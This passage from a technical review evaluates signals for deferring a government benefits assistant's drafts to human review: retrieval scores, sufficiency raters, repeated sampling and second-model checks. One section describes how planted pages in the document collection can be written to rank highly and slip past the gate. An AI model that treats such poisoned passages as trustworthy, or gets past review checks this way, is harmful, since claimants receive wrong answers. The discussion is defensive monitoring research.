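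A failure here means at least one needed passage was missing from the top five. The model would still answer some of those questions correctly, because it might already know the missing fact, and it would still misread the passages from some complete searches. So the improvement in released answers could be quite different from the improvement in searches.

Question length was one of the strongest inputs. Removing it hurt performance more than removing any other input on MuSiQue, and on a second dataset, 2WikiMultiHopQA, length alone ranked questions as well as all nine inputs together. So the trigger works partly by spotting complicated questions, which is useful because length doesn't depend on the collection. But claimants often write long messages about simple problems, so the office would have to fit the weights on its own questions. It would also need to choose the cut-off carefully,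 because simply tuning it to meet a target missed that target on new questions more than half the time.

Results were weaker when the system used dense search alone, without follow-up searches or a language model to judge the candidates. The search then failed on 62.1% of the MuSiQue questions. Bacellar measures performance by the area under the accuracy curve, which is roughly the average success rate over all levels of coverage. With dense search alone, this area was 0.556, compared with 0.366 for random ranking. With the full pipeline, it was 0.790, compared with 0.576. The confidence score therefore improved on random ranking nearly as much with dense search alone, but a gate on this weaker search would still let through many questions with evidence missing. Bacellar also proves that inputs like these can reduce failures only if they carry some information about success, so a cleverer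 formula cannot fix a trigger whose inputs carry none.

### The midwifery system with no usable cut-off

Ren looked for a retrieval trigger for the Zanzibar assistant and concluded that none was good enough. Over 6,228 question-passage pairs, cosine similarity separated relevant passages from irrelevant ones with an AUROC of 0.72. The top passage's lead over the other retrieved passages had an AUROC of 0.57. As a rule of thumb, Ren had set 0.80 as the level at which a single cut-off becomes worth using.

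The results at individual cut-offs show why 0.72 was disappointing. About 20% of the passages fully answered the question. A cut-off of 0.50 kept 90% of these, but they made up only 26% of everything it kept. Raising the cut-off to 0.60 increased that share to 41% but discarded more than three-quarters of the passages that fully answered the question.

Ren also tested whether the score could predict when retrieval would improve the answer. On 300 questions, it did no better than chance (AUROC 0.50). Better predictions could have helped, since choosing perfectly between answering with and without passages would have raised the share of key facts in the answers from 0.297 to 0.354. The test used a different model and prompt from the ones Ren deployed, so the exact figures may not apply to the finished system.

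The numbers here are not far from those of Holdcroft and colleagues and of Bacellar, although the conclusions appear to conflict. An AUROC of 0.72 is near the top of the range that Holdcroft and colleagues report for easy questions. The conclusions differ largely because the tasks differ. Ren wanted one cut-off to decide, with nobody to ask, whether a nurse's answer should use the guidelines. The benefits office only needs to choose 200 drafts out of 1,000 for review, and even a mediocre ranking is better than choosing at random. Ren also tested whether retrieval helps, while a deferral gate needs to predict whether the final answer is wrong.

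The midwifery result is still a warning about systems whose search already works well. The pooled results of seven retrievers contained a relevant passage for 96.5% of one set of clinical questions. Most of the problems came from how the small model used the passages, which no score computed before the draft can detect. Ren expects any usable signal to come from the answers.

### Checking whether the passages contain an answer

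If closeness is only a stand-in for evidence, a trigger can test the text of the passages for evidence directly. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard definition of sufficiency. The context, meaning the retrieved passages together, is sufficient for a question if and only if some answer is plausible given the information in it. A "plausible" answer here is one of the right kind, such as a place for a question about a birthplace.

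Context is insufficient if its information is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for answering which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas as well as in France. The context becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

Because the definition doesn't require knowing the right answer, a system can apply it to live questions. Joren and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro the definition with one worked example and had it label 115 difficult cases that people had already labelled. Its labels matched theirs in 93% of cases. With so few cases, its accuracy on similar material could plausibly be between about 87% and 96%. A smaller model, which checked long contexts piece by piece, reached 88%.

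The obvious gate, which defers every question with insufficient context, would also defer many questions that the model would answer correctly. The models that Joren and colleagues tested correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient context. Many of the answers were already in the models' memory. In other cases, the passages supplied one step of the reasoning and the model supplied the next from memory, or the question had only two possible answers and the model guessed right. Some cases were rater errors.

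For the office, this would mean spending a large share of its reviews on drafts that were fine. Drafts without sufficient context are still much riskier than average, and with unlimited reviewers it would probably be worth checking them all. But on MuSiQue, the rater labeled the context insufficient for 55.4% of questions, and a similar rate at the office would produce 554 deferrals a day. The office can review only 200 a day, and a yes-or-no label provides no basis for choosing among them.

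The label also misses every type B error by design, since the retrieved text contains the right passage in those cases. Joren and colleagues found that models given sufficient context still produced wrong answers, usually more often than they declined to answer. They therefore combined the label with the model's own confidence in a logistic regression. At about 70% coverage on one dataset, this raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy by more than 5 points compared with confidence alone. For a smaller model on MuSiQue, the regression gave the label a weight of zero.

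### When the rater makes the same mistakes

One advantage of a retrieval score is that computing it doesn't require a language model to understand the passages. A sufficiency rater loses part of this advantage because it reads the same text as the answering model, often with the same kind of network.

In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) gave raters a harder test. They took questions with sufficient evidence and created or collected close counterparts without it, for example by replacing the passage that gives Bong's birth year with one about an award that *Parasite* won. They then counted how often a rater scored the sufficient version higher, counting ties as half. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, with the prompt from Joren and colleagues, averaged 0.784, where guessing would score 0.5. It gave both versions the same label in 26% to 57% of the pairs, depending on the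 dataset. A model with 1.5 billion parameters and the same prompt scored 0.540.

Models that answer questions also did badly on such material. Chen and colleagues told 12 of them to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer, but they still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the unsupported questions. The models were fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters. Even so, an office that uses the same model to answer and to rate should not treat the rating as an independent check.

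Chen and colleagues' alternative, RINSE, splits the job into three narrower tests and adds up the scores. One test checks whether some passage covers each short stretch of the question. Another uses a small question-answering model to look for a span of text that scores higher than "no answer". The third has a 1.5-billion-parameter model read the passages together, then measures how far its internal state lies in the direction typical of sufficient evidence. RINSE averaged 0.837 and took 36.5 milliseconds per question on one graphics processor.

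Each test does poorly on some cases that another handles better. When the key fact was deleted from invented news stories, plenty of other plausible names and dates remained, so the span test scored 0.508, close to guessing, while the coverage test scored 0.799. When people wrote questions that resembled a passage but couldn't be answered from it, the coverage test scored only 0.579 and the internal-state test scored 0.712.

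RINSE was much less effective as a gate than these scores suggest. Placing it in front of the 12 models reduced the share of unsupported questions they answered from 63.6% to 51.1%, but also reduced the share of supported questions they answered from 86.1% to 78.3%. One likely reason for the smaller effect is that the headline score compares two sets of evidence for the same question or source, while a gate must apply a single cut-off to unrelated questions.

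Another way to avoid relying on a model's judgement is to test sufficiency with logic. *Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough* (2026) counts a context as sufficient when fixed if-then rules can derive the answer from the facts it states. If the passages state that Bong directed *Parasite* and that Bong was born in 1969, the rules can derive the director's year of birth. If the second fact is missing, the system abstains and reports which fact is missing, which a reviewer could use to decide where to look. Given the same evidence, this method matched the labels of a fast commercial model without an extra model call. The guarantee holds only if the system has correctly identified which facts the question requires and how they connect.

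A system that finds its evidence insufficient could search again before deferring to a person, but further searching can make it more likely to answer when it should decline. *DeclineCraft* (2026) measured how often models correctly declined questions across 40 configurations. The average rose from 17.1% without retrieval to 56.4% with a single search, then fell to 46.4% when the system could search repeatedly. In one case, a model that had correctly declined after one search went on to find a passage about creatures called Magma Cubes and used it to answer a question about an unfamiliar entity. More searching returns more passages on the topic, any of which the model could mistake for an answer. If the office allows a second search, it should run the sufficiency trigger again on the new passages.

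### Learning which passages the model can use

Sufficiency depends only on the question and the passages, but a trigger can also learn to predict whether a particular model will answer correctly from them. In *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata (2025) gave a model one retrieved passage at a time and recorded its answers. When asked who sings with Reba on a certain song, the model correctly answered Linda Davis from one passage but gave wrong names from two others about Reba's duets.

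Each passage gets a usefulness value v = (a + e)/2, where a is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, and e, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the passage supports the answer. A small network then learns to predict v from the question and passage alone. At run time, the network scores every retrieved passage, and the gate defers the question if even the highest score is too low.

With Google's Gemma 2 9B as the answering model, this trigger had an AUROC of 0.79 for detecting wrong answers on the SQuAD dataset, against 0.64 for a method that samples ten answers and measures their disagreement. On questions about things that don't exist, the figures were 0.81 and 0.59. With Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions, the trigger did worse than a prompt that had the model assess its own answer, scoring 0.78 against 0.88. The trigger takes much less compute than sampling because it needs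 no repeated answers.

It works because it is trained on a graded record of the answering model's own successes and failures. When Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata removed correctness from the ranking part of the training and kept only the measure of support, the average AUROC for Gemma fell from 0.79 to 0.71. The graded record may also help the trigger catch type B errors, which retrieval scores and sufficiency labels miss, because the trigger can learn what kinds of passage the model tends to misread.

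Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata trained a separate predictor for each model and dataset, so an office would have to collect new labels when its vendor replaces the model. They tested short factual answers, mostly ones that a single Wikipedia passage can supply. Long explanations, or answers that combine several rules, may need a different way of combining passage scores than taking the highest one. Simpler inputs may help offices that lack the labels to train such a predictor on passages. *Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found that combining several kinds of input gave the most accurate estimates. The inputs it proposes include measures of document quality and readability.

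Type C is still a problem here. Suppose the model reads the outdated appeal page and answers "30 days", which the page fully supports. If the training labels use the new rule, a is 0 and e is 1, so v is 0.5, whereas a wrong answer that its passage doesn't support gets 0. A second part of the training, which uses only correctness, should lower the prediction. If the labels predate the change, the predictor learns to score the outdated page highly.

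### Passages that support a wrong answer

Sufficient context can contain a wrong answer. Joren and colleagues allow this deliberately because a live system has no answer key to check against. The outdated page is sufficient because it states a period for appeals. It would also pass RINSE's checks, since it covers the question and contains a clear span to extract, and the if-then rules would validly derive "30 days" from it. The altered passages Setiawan used, which were genuine except for one swapped name, would pass for the same reason.

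The definition can still catch an outdated page in one case. If the search returns both the old page and the new one, and nothing shows which is in force, the context is contradictory and therefore insufficient. A rater that detects the conflict can then trigger a deferral. The office therefore has a reason to retrieve more than one source on rules that change often, and to avoid filtering out near-duplicates before the rater checks them.

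Anyone who can add text to the collection, or to a website that it copies, can also plant a page that resembles likely questions and states a wrong answer plainly. A high score protects little against this, given the biases that Fayyaz and colleagues measured. Their synthetic documents contained no answer but still outranked documents that contained one, and they left performance 34% lower than with no documents at all. A planted page that names a popular wrong answer might also benefit from the bias that Avigad and colleagues found.

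Unlike an outdated page, a planted page can be written to get past the gate. The same qualities that bring it to the top of the search also keep the triggers from firing. A rater could still notice if one planted page conflicts with a genuine page in the same results. But if planted pages fill all the places in the results, nothing there contradicts them, and the office has to rely on information from outside the text, such as who added a page, when, and who approved it.

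## Triggers from repeated sampling of one model

Retrieval scores can't show whether the model misread a passage, so a trigger for type B errors usually has to examine the answers themselves. One simple method is to ask the same model the same question several times and compare its answers. A model that reads the appeals page correctly should answer "60 days" every time, while one that confuses two deadlines on the page may give one in some answers and the other in the rest.

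### From ten answers to one number

A language model normally picks each token at random, with more likely tokens picked more often. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so ten runs produce the same answer. The system therefore samples its k answers at a higher temperature, often between 0.5 and 1.

It then groups the answers by meaning, because "60 days" and "You have sixty days" are the same answer. A common method uses a small natural language inference model, which estimates whether one text implies another. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other. The spread of the groups gives the trigger its score. The majority share is the share of answers in the largest group. Semantic entropy is

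H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i.

Suppose six of ten answers to the appeal question say 30 days, three say 60 and one says 90. The majority share is 0.6, and the entropy is

0.6 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.90.

The entropy of ten sampled answers would be 2.30 if they all differed. If all ten say 30 days, the majority share is 1 and the entropy is 0, the least suspect score possible. The gate then releases the draft, even if the right answer is 60 days.

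Majority share and entropy don't always rank drafts the same way. An even split between two answers is more suspect than the split of six, three and one by majority share (0.5 against 0.6), but less suspect by entropy (0.69 against 0.90).

The grouping step can easily separate answers that agree. When Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) asked a model for the capital of Australia in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, several answers named Canberra but added invented details. Those answers no longer implied one another, so the entropy reached its maximum although nearly all the answers agreed. The researchers fixed this by extracting the short answer first and grouping only that. An office whose assistant writes whole paragraphs would need the same step to avoid false alarms on many good drafts.

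### What the extra answers cost

With k = 10, the office pays for 10,000 drafts a day instead of 1,000, and 9,000 of them are for questions its model answers correctly anyway. It also needs up to 90 implication checks per question, because ten answers form 45 pairs and each pair needs a check in both directions.

Fewer samples may be enough. Pishehvar and colleagues varied the number of samples on 250 school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset, using the 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. The AUROC for spotting the model's errors was 0.791 with three samples, 0.865 with five and 0.862 with ten. Three samples can only all agree, split two to one or all differ, so many drafts get the same score.

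The extra answers can also improve the draft. Under a method called self-consistency, the system sends out the majority answer instead of the first one. In the same runs, the small model's accuracy with majority voting rose from 31.2% with three samples to 39.2% with ten. But if price is proportional to size, ten calls to this model cost nearly as much as one call to the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, which got 48.4% right. An office that uses a small model should check whether the money would be better spent on a stronger one.

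Teams that run their own model can also speed up sampling. Repeated answers often share their opening words and the filler around the key fact, and *Decoding Memories* (2025) uses this repetition to generate samples up to three times faster without detecting fewer errors.

A signal that requires no model calls sometimes works about as well as repeated sampling. On synthetic arithmetic problems, Pishehvar and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.830 and 0.867 for semantic entropy in two runs. A rule that multiplied the number of digits by the number of operations scored 0.839 and 0.830. On GSM8K, entropy was clearly better, at 0.871 against 0.649 for the number of steps in the reference solution. Question length alone did well in one of Bacellar's retrieval tests, so the office should test it against sampling before adopting sampling.

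### Errors the model repeats every time

Repeated sampling can only catch an error if the model's answers sometimes differ. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors that models repeat consistently. They took a model's answer at temperature zero and drew 15 more at temperature 0.5. If the first answer was wrong and all 15 samples meant the same thing, they counted it as a self-consistent error. They called every other wrong answer inconsistent.

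This definition is strict. If a model gives the same wrong answer nine times in ten, at least one of 15 samples will usually differ, so the error counts as inconsistent. But if a gate draws only five samples, all five will give that wrong answer 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Such a gate can therefore miss a larger share of errors than Tan and colleagues would call self-consistent.

They tested several detectors on four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters: two sizes of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and a Mistral model. The questions came from SciQ (science) and TriviaQA (trivia). For each model and dataset, they built two test sets with equal numbers of errors, one whose errors were all self-consistent and one whose errors were all inconsistent. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC across the eight model-dataset combinations.

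| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Average token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Model judges its own answer true or false | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe of the model's internal states | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Same probe plus a second model's states | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

Semantic entropy is the best of the three training-free detectors at catching inconsistent errors and the worst at catching self-consistent ones. An AUROC below 0.5 means that wrong answers tended to look safer than right ones. The low scores on self-consistent errors follow from how those errors are defined. If every wrong answer has zero entropy, it can at best tie with the right answers that also have zero entropy, and a tie counts as half. If 80% of right answers have zero entropy, the AUROC is therefore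 0.40. The few scores slightly above 0.5 probably arose because the detector used ten samples rather than the 15 used to define the errors.

Other work finds that sampling measures consistency rather than truth. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy with five samples on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions, and reported an AUROC of 0.58. Average entropy was 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, so the model's answers varied little in either case. Ganesh and Shokri (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, reached the same conclusion about detection techniques more generally.

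Tan and colleagues counted inconsistent and self-consistent errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made markedly fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

A trigger based on semantic entropy can get worse at detecting errors when the model improves. Suppose 20 of the office's 100 daily errors are self-consistent, and semantic entropy has an AUROC of 0.90 on the inconsistent errors and 0.45 on the self-consistent ones. Its overall AUROC is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.81. The office then moves to a larger model that makes only 20 inconsistent errors but still makes the 20 self-consistent ones. Total errors fall from 100 to 40, but half of them are now self-consistent, so the AUROC drops to about 0.68.

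### Reading a second model's internal states

*Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) points out that a self-consistent error can defeat majority voting as well as the trigger. More samples from the same model won't help, but a different model may not make the same mistake. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. One way to use this difference is to compare the answers of two models, which the next section covers.

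Tan and colleagues used it without having the second model write an answer. Their starting point is a probe, a small neural network that takes a model's internal activity at the last token of an answer and estimates whether the answer is wrong. They trained one probe on the answering model. They then gave the question and the finished answer to a second model, the verifier, and trained another probe on its internal activity. The final score is

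(1 − λ) × (score from the answering model) + λ × (score from the verifier),

with λ chosen on separate validation questions. The verifier only has to process the text once, which takes far less computation than drawing ten more answers.

The last two rows of the table show a substantial gain on self-consistent errors. Those rows come from probes trained on one dataset and tested on the other, which is the more realistic test for an office whose questions change. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored higher, from 0.81 to 0.93 with the verifier included.

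Verifiers from another model family worked better than ones of similar size from the same family, and larger verifiers worked better than smaller ones. For Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ, the answering model's own probe scored 0.825. Adding a 3-billion-parameter Llama raised this to 0.845, and adding the 70-billion-parameter Llama raised it to 0.879. The large Llama's probe scored 0.874 by itself. An office that buys answers from a vendor usually can't see inside the vendor's model, but it could run an open model as verifier and lose little. It would need graded answers to train the probe. These tests used short factual questions without retrieved passages.

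### Repeated errors in 2026 models

The models in that study were small and are now old. Newer results use different measures, but they suggest that repeated errors make up a large part of what the best models still get wrong.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 current models on 544 elementary prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture, six times each. It grouped the prompts in fours and scored how often a model would answer all four correctly in four attempts each. On average, about half of the shortfall from a perfect score came from prompts that a model failed all six times.

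The strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, made nearly all its errors on questions it got wrong in all four attempts. It answered correctly 97.8% of the time, and its chance of at least one success in four attempts was only 97.9%. For Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the weakest of the 18 models, the figures were 68.7% and 83.6%. A trigger that relies on variation between attempts could therefore catch a much larger share of the weaker model's errors.

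These counts somewhat overstate the problem, because a model can fail six times without repeating the same wrong answer. If it counts five mugs, then six, then three, the disagreement would still set off the trigger. Most of the wrong answers also came from misreading images, which is fairly different from misreading a page about benefits.

In *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) drew 50 answers per question from five commercial models and grouped them by meaning. On the short factual questions of SimpleQA, the largest group held 83.5% of Claude Opus 4.6's answers on average, but that group's answer was right only 48.2% of the time. Even if all 50 answers had agreed whenever the largest group was right, its share on the other questions would have averaged at least 68%. Low agreement would flag some of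 those errors, but many would show as much agreement as right answers.

The majority share also overestimates, on average, how often the model would repeat its answer, because the same samples are used to choose the answer and measure its support. If a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, the more common one appears 6.2 times in ten samples on average, for a share of 0.62 instead of 0.50. Wang and colleagues remove this bias by choosing the answer with half of the samples and measuring its share in the other half. A gate that only ranks drafts can mostly ignore the bias. But neither version of the share is the probability that the answer is right, so the office shouldn't use 1 minus the share as p in its cost rule.

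On some kinds of question, the newest models' answers hardly vary. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) ran 270 prompts ten times each and found largely consistent answers on 97.0% of them from GPT 5.5 and 92.2% from Claude 4.7. If answers to the office's questions were as consistent as GPT 5.5's, only about 30 of its 1,000 drafts would show clear disagreement. The other 170 or so of its 200 reviews would have to go to drafts with little or no disagreement, and the trigger gives little help in choosing among those.

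Disagreement between runs can be informative even when each answer looks good. Claude 4.7 was asked in separate runs whether HTTPS, the encrypted web protocol, makes a site safe. One answer was that HTTPS guarantees encryption and domain validation, and another was that it guarantees only encryption. Both answers had quality scores of 9 or above.

### Resampling with the same passages

In a RAG system, the simplest way to resample is to search once and give the model the same passages every time, so only its reading of them can vary. This can expose a type B error, for example if the model confuses two defendants' sentences in some answers but not in others. The trigger does not fire if the wording of a page leads the model to the same misreading every time.

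Whether repeated sampling reveals a type A error depends on what the search returned. If the passages contain nothing useful, the model may invent a different deadline each time. But in the earlier pension example, the passages included a clear deadline for housing benefit, and all ten answers might repeat it. Type C errors usually produce no disagreement, because the page gives 30 days and the model reads it correctly each time, so all ten answers are wrong in the same way.

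Evidence is mixed on how well uncertainty tracks error once passages are supplied. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata found an AUROC of 0.64 for sampling on SQuAD, well below the figures for inconsistent errors without passages. In *URAG*, Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2026) turned open questions into multiple-choice ones and measured uncertainty by counting how many options a system had to keep to include the right answer about 90% of the time. More accurate RAG methods tended to keep fewer options, with a correlation of −0.76.

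That correlation compares the averages of whole systems, so it doesn't show that uncertainty separates right from wrong answers within one system, which a gate requires. The correlation also has a large exception on one set of general questions, where a basic RAG method was right 68% of the time and kept 2.29 options on average. REPLUG, which runs the model on each passage separately and combines the resulting probabilities, was right 67% of the time but kept 3.72. A cut-off suited to the first system would defer far too many answers from the second. Nguyen and colleagues also report that the link between accuracy and uncertainty breaks down when the search returns irrelevant passages.

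### Varying the search as well

A gate can get more from each sample if it also varies what the model reads. Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning*, developed a method for this called R2C. It works with systems that alternate between reasoning and searching until they have an answer. The system first answers the question normally and records each step. For each extra sample, R2C applies one of three changes, chosen at random:

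- It picks a step and rewords the search query.
- It picks a step, tells the model to treat the passages found so far as unhelpful, and has it search again.
- It goes to the final answer and has the model check whether the passages support it and whether it answers the question, with a new search if not.

The system then continues from that point to a new answer. The confidence score is the share of new answers that match the original.

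Soudani and colleagues compared R2C with methods that vary less. They used 500 questions from each of three datasets and tested five systems built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Each method drew ten extra answers.

| What varies between samples | Average AUROC | Different documents retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| Only the final step, with all documents kept | 0.706 | 5.8 |
| The whole process, restarted from the question | 0.743 | 15.4 |
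| Everything after a random step | 0.765 | 16.4 |
| R2C's three changes | 0.820 | 24.7 |

The methods that retrieved more documents did better, which suggests that part of the uncertainty comes from the search. In one of the 15 combinations of system and dataset, though, a method that kept the documents fixed scored 0.813 and R2C scored 0.758. Semantic entropy averaged only 0.575, compared with 0.743 for simple agreement with the original answer. Soudani and colleagues put this down to its heavy use of token probabilities. An office can avoid that problem by counting the answers in each group, as in the example of ten answers above.

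R2C also needs fewer samples. It reached an AUROC of about 0.77 with three extra answers and about 700 tokens, while the restart methods needed ten answers and about 1,700 tokens to match it. The samples don't depend on one another, so a system can run them in parallel, and the claimant waits about as long as one extra answer takes.

These results may not carry over directly to the benefits office. The five systems answered only about 10% to 42% of the questions correctly, whereas the office's assistant is right 90% of the time. The answers in the tests were also short names or facts. R2C did about as well with the commercial model GPT-4o-mini, averaging 0.835 against 0.727 for restarting from the question. Ganesh and Shokri found that RAG can add inconsistencies of its own, so varying the search may also cause false alarms.

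For type C errors, varied search helps only if the collection contains the current rule. Suppose the old page uses the word "appealing" for contesting a decision and the new one uses "challenging". A search in the claimant's words finds the old page, but a reworded query may find the new one. If three of ten answers then give 60 days, the majority share falls to 0.7 and the trigger can fire. Even then, the model may read both pages and follow the wrong one. In Nguyen and colleagues' example about coffee in pregnancy, one document says coffee is safe, another warns against too much, and the model confidently repeats the first. If the office never added the new page, no reworded query can find it, and all ten answers will still give 30 days.

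## Triggers from disagreement between models

Resampling cannot expose a wrong deadline that the model gives every time. A different model may give another answer, and the gate can defer the draft when the two conflict. To detect a conflict, the system can have the second model write its own answer and compare the two. It takes less compute to have the second model read the first model's answer and check whether it assigns the words a low probability.

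### Comparing two written answers

To compare answers, the office sends each question and its passages to a second model, then checks whether the two answers mean the same thing. This takes 1,000 extra drafts a day, against 9,000 for a trigger that draws ten samples. The trigger misses a wrong draft only if the second model is also wrong and gives the same wrong answer, so its miss rate is

P(second model wrong | draft wrong) × P(same wrong answer | both wrong).

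Suppose each model is wrong on 100 of the day's 1,000 questions, both are wrong on 40, and their wrong answers match on 24 of those 40. The trigger misses those 24 wrong drafts. It fires on the other 76 wrong drafts and on 60 correct drafts where only the second model is wrong, for a total of 136 deferrals, which is within the limit of 200. If the models failed independently, both would be wrong on only 10 questions, and at the same matching rate the trigger would miss 6 wrong drafts.

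The office therefore needs to know how often the models fail on the same questions and how often their wrong answers match. Most published figures cover only one of these.

### Measuring a second model's surprise

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, proposed the cheaper check. The second model, or verifier, processes the question and the finished answer in a single pass and writes nothing. At each position in the answer, it assigns a probability to the token that the first model chose. Cross-model perplexity is

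exp(−(1/T) Σ ln pₜ),

where T is the number of tokens in the answer and pₜ is the verifier's probability for token t, given the question and the answer so far. The lowest possible value is 1, when the verifier gives every token a probability of 1. In one example, Llama-3-8B says that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. Qwen2.5-7B assigns "1942" a low probability, so the perplexity is high and the trigger fires.

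If the office's draft is "30 days" and the verifier gives "30" a probability of 0.02 and "days" 0.98, the perplexity is 1/√(0.02 × 0.98) = 7.1. The perplexity is 1.06 for the draft "60 days", whose words have probabilities of 0.90 and 0.98.

This signal is weaker in long answers. In a 100-token answer where the other 99 tokens each have a probability of 0.98, perplexity is 1.06 with the wrong number and 1.02 with the right one. Ordinary differences in phrasing could easily hide that gap, so the office should probably score only the tokens that state the key fact. Gorbett and Jana found that scoring only the final number was almost as useful as scoring the whole solution for deciding which maths problems to pass to a stronger model.

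The experiments used pairs from seven small models with 270 million to 8 billion parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, cross-model perplexity had a mean AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own token entropy. The gain was largest when Qwen2.5-7B checked OLMo-3 7B. OLMo's own entropy scored 0.503, close to guessing, while cross-model perplexity scored 0.896.

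The verifier's perplexity scored lower than the first model's own signals in 3 of the 15 MMLU pairs. In two of these, the verifier was at most one percentage point more accurate than the model it checked. For example, OLMo and Mistral-7B were equally accurate, and OLMo's perplexity scored 0.584 on Mistral's answers, against 0.720 for Mistral's own entropy. Perplexity also scored lower on average on trivia questions, at 0.656 against 0.732 with passages supplied and 0.750 against 0.779 without. Gorbett and Jana attribute such results to verifiers having the same gaps in knowledge as the models they check. A verifier can also give a right answer a low probability because it gives a different wording a higher one.

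A related measure, cross-model entropy, is the entropy of the verifier's probabilities at each position, averaged over the answer. It depends on how unsure the verifier is at each position, not on which token the first model chose at that position. The table gives mean AUROCs for both measures and other triggers, for pairs in which the verifier was more than five points more accurate than the first model.

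| Trigger | MMLU | Trivia with passages | Trivia without passages | GSM8K maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier's yes-or-no verdict on the answer | 0.518 | 0.510 | 0.526 | 0.603 |
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.749 | 0.679 | 0.761 | 0.623 |
| Cross-model entropy | 0.628 | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.621 |
| Comparing two written answers | 0.756 | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.898 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.611 | 0.747 | 0.804 | 0.728 |

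Comparing written answers beat both single-pass measures on every dataset. It takes more computation because the verifier has to generate an answer token by token, but the increase is modest when answers are short. The comparison also beat ten samples from one model on the trivia questions with passages, which are the closest match to the office's work.

The 0.898 on maths is less impressive because some of the verifiers were far more accurate than the models they checked, so their answers served almost as an answer key. If the office has a second model that much better, it should use that model to write the drafts. Gorbett and Jana tested no frontier models and no verifier less accurate than the model it checked, so their results provide little evidence on whether a cheap model can check an expensive one.

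### How often wrong answers match

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, where each question has three wrong options, they did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they chose randomly among the wrong options. Among 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

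Kim and colleagues found that pairs of more accurate models were more likely to give the same answer when both were wrong, even after controlling for shared developers. Using models from different companies also doesn't guarantee different errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

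These models are old, but newer ones show the same tendency. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while Gemini alone was right on 90.5%.

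Even so, all 15 models failed together on only 5 questions. If Gemini wrote the answers and the other 14 checked them, at least one checker would be right on 24 of Gemini's 29 errors. But all 15 were right on only 95 questions, so a gate that deferred whenever any checker disagreed would also defer 181 of Gemini's 276 right answers. A few accurate checkers would be more practical than a large panel in which any one member can trigger a deferral.

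The Colombian questions also show that disagreement between models may miss type C errors. Only one of the 15 models correctly answered a question about a 2024 Constitutional Court ruling, and Manrique and colleagues suggest that the ruling was too recent for the models' training data. The models had no internet access, so they could not look it up. A second model without internet access may give the same outdated rule as the office's old page.

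### Nine judges worth about two votes

Another way to measure independence is to correlate the models' errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer.

Kohli recorded each judge's result on each pair as 1 for an error and 0 for a right answer, then calculated the correlation between every two judges. The average correlation, φ, was 0.391. If k votes each have variance v and every two have correlation φ, the variance of their average is

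v × (1 + (k − 1)φ)/k.

The average of n independent votes has variance v/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes,

n = k/(1 + (k − 1)φ).

The nine judges are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9/4.128 = 2.18 independent votes. With the same correlation, two judges would be equivalent to 1.44 votes and five to 1.95. Adding more judges could never raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

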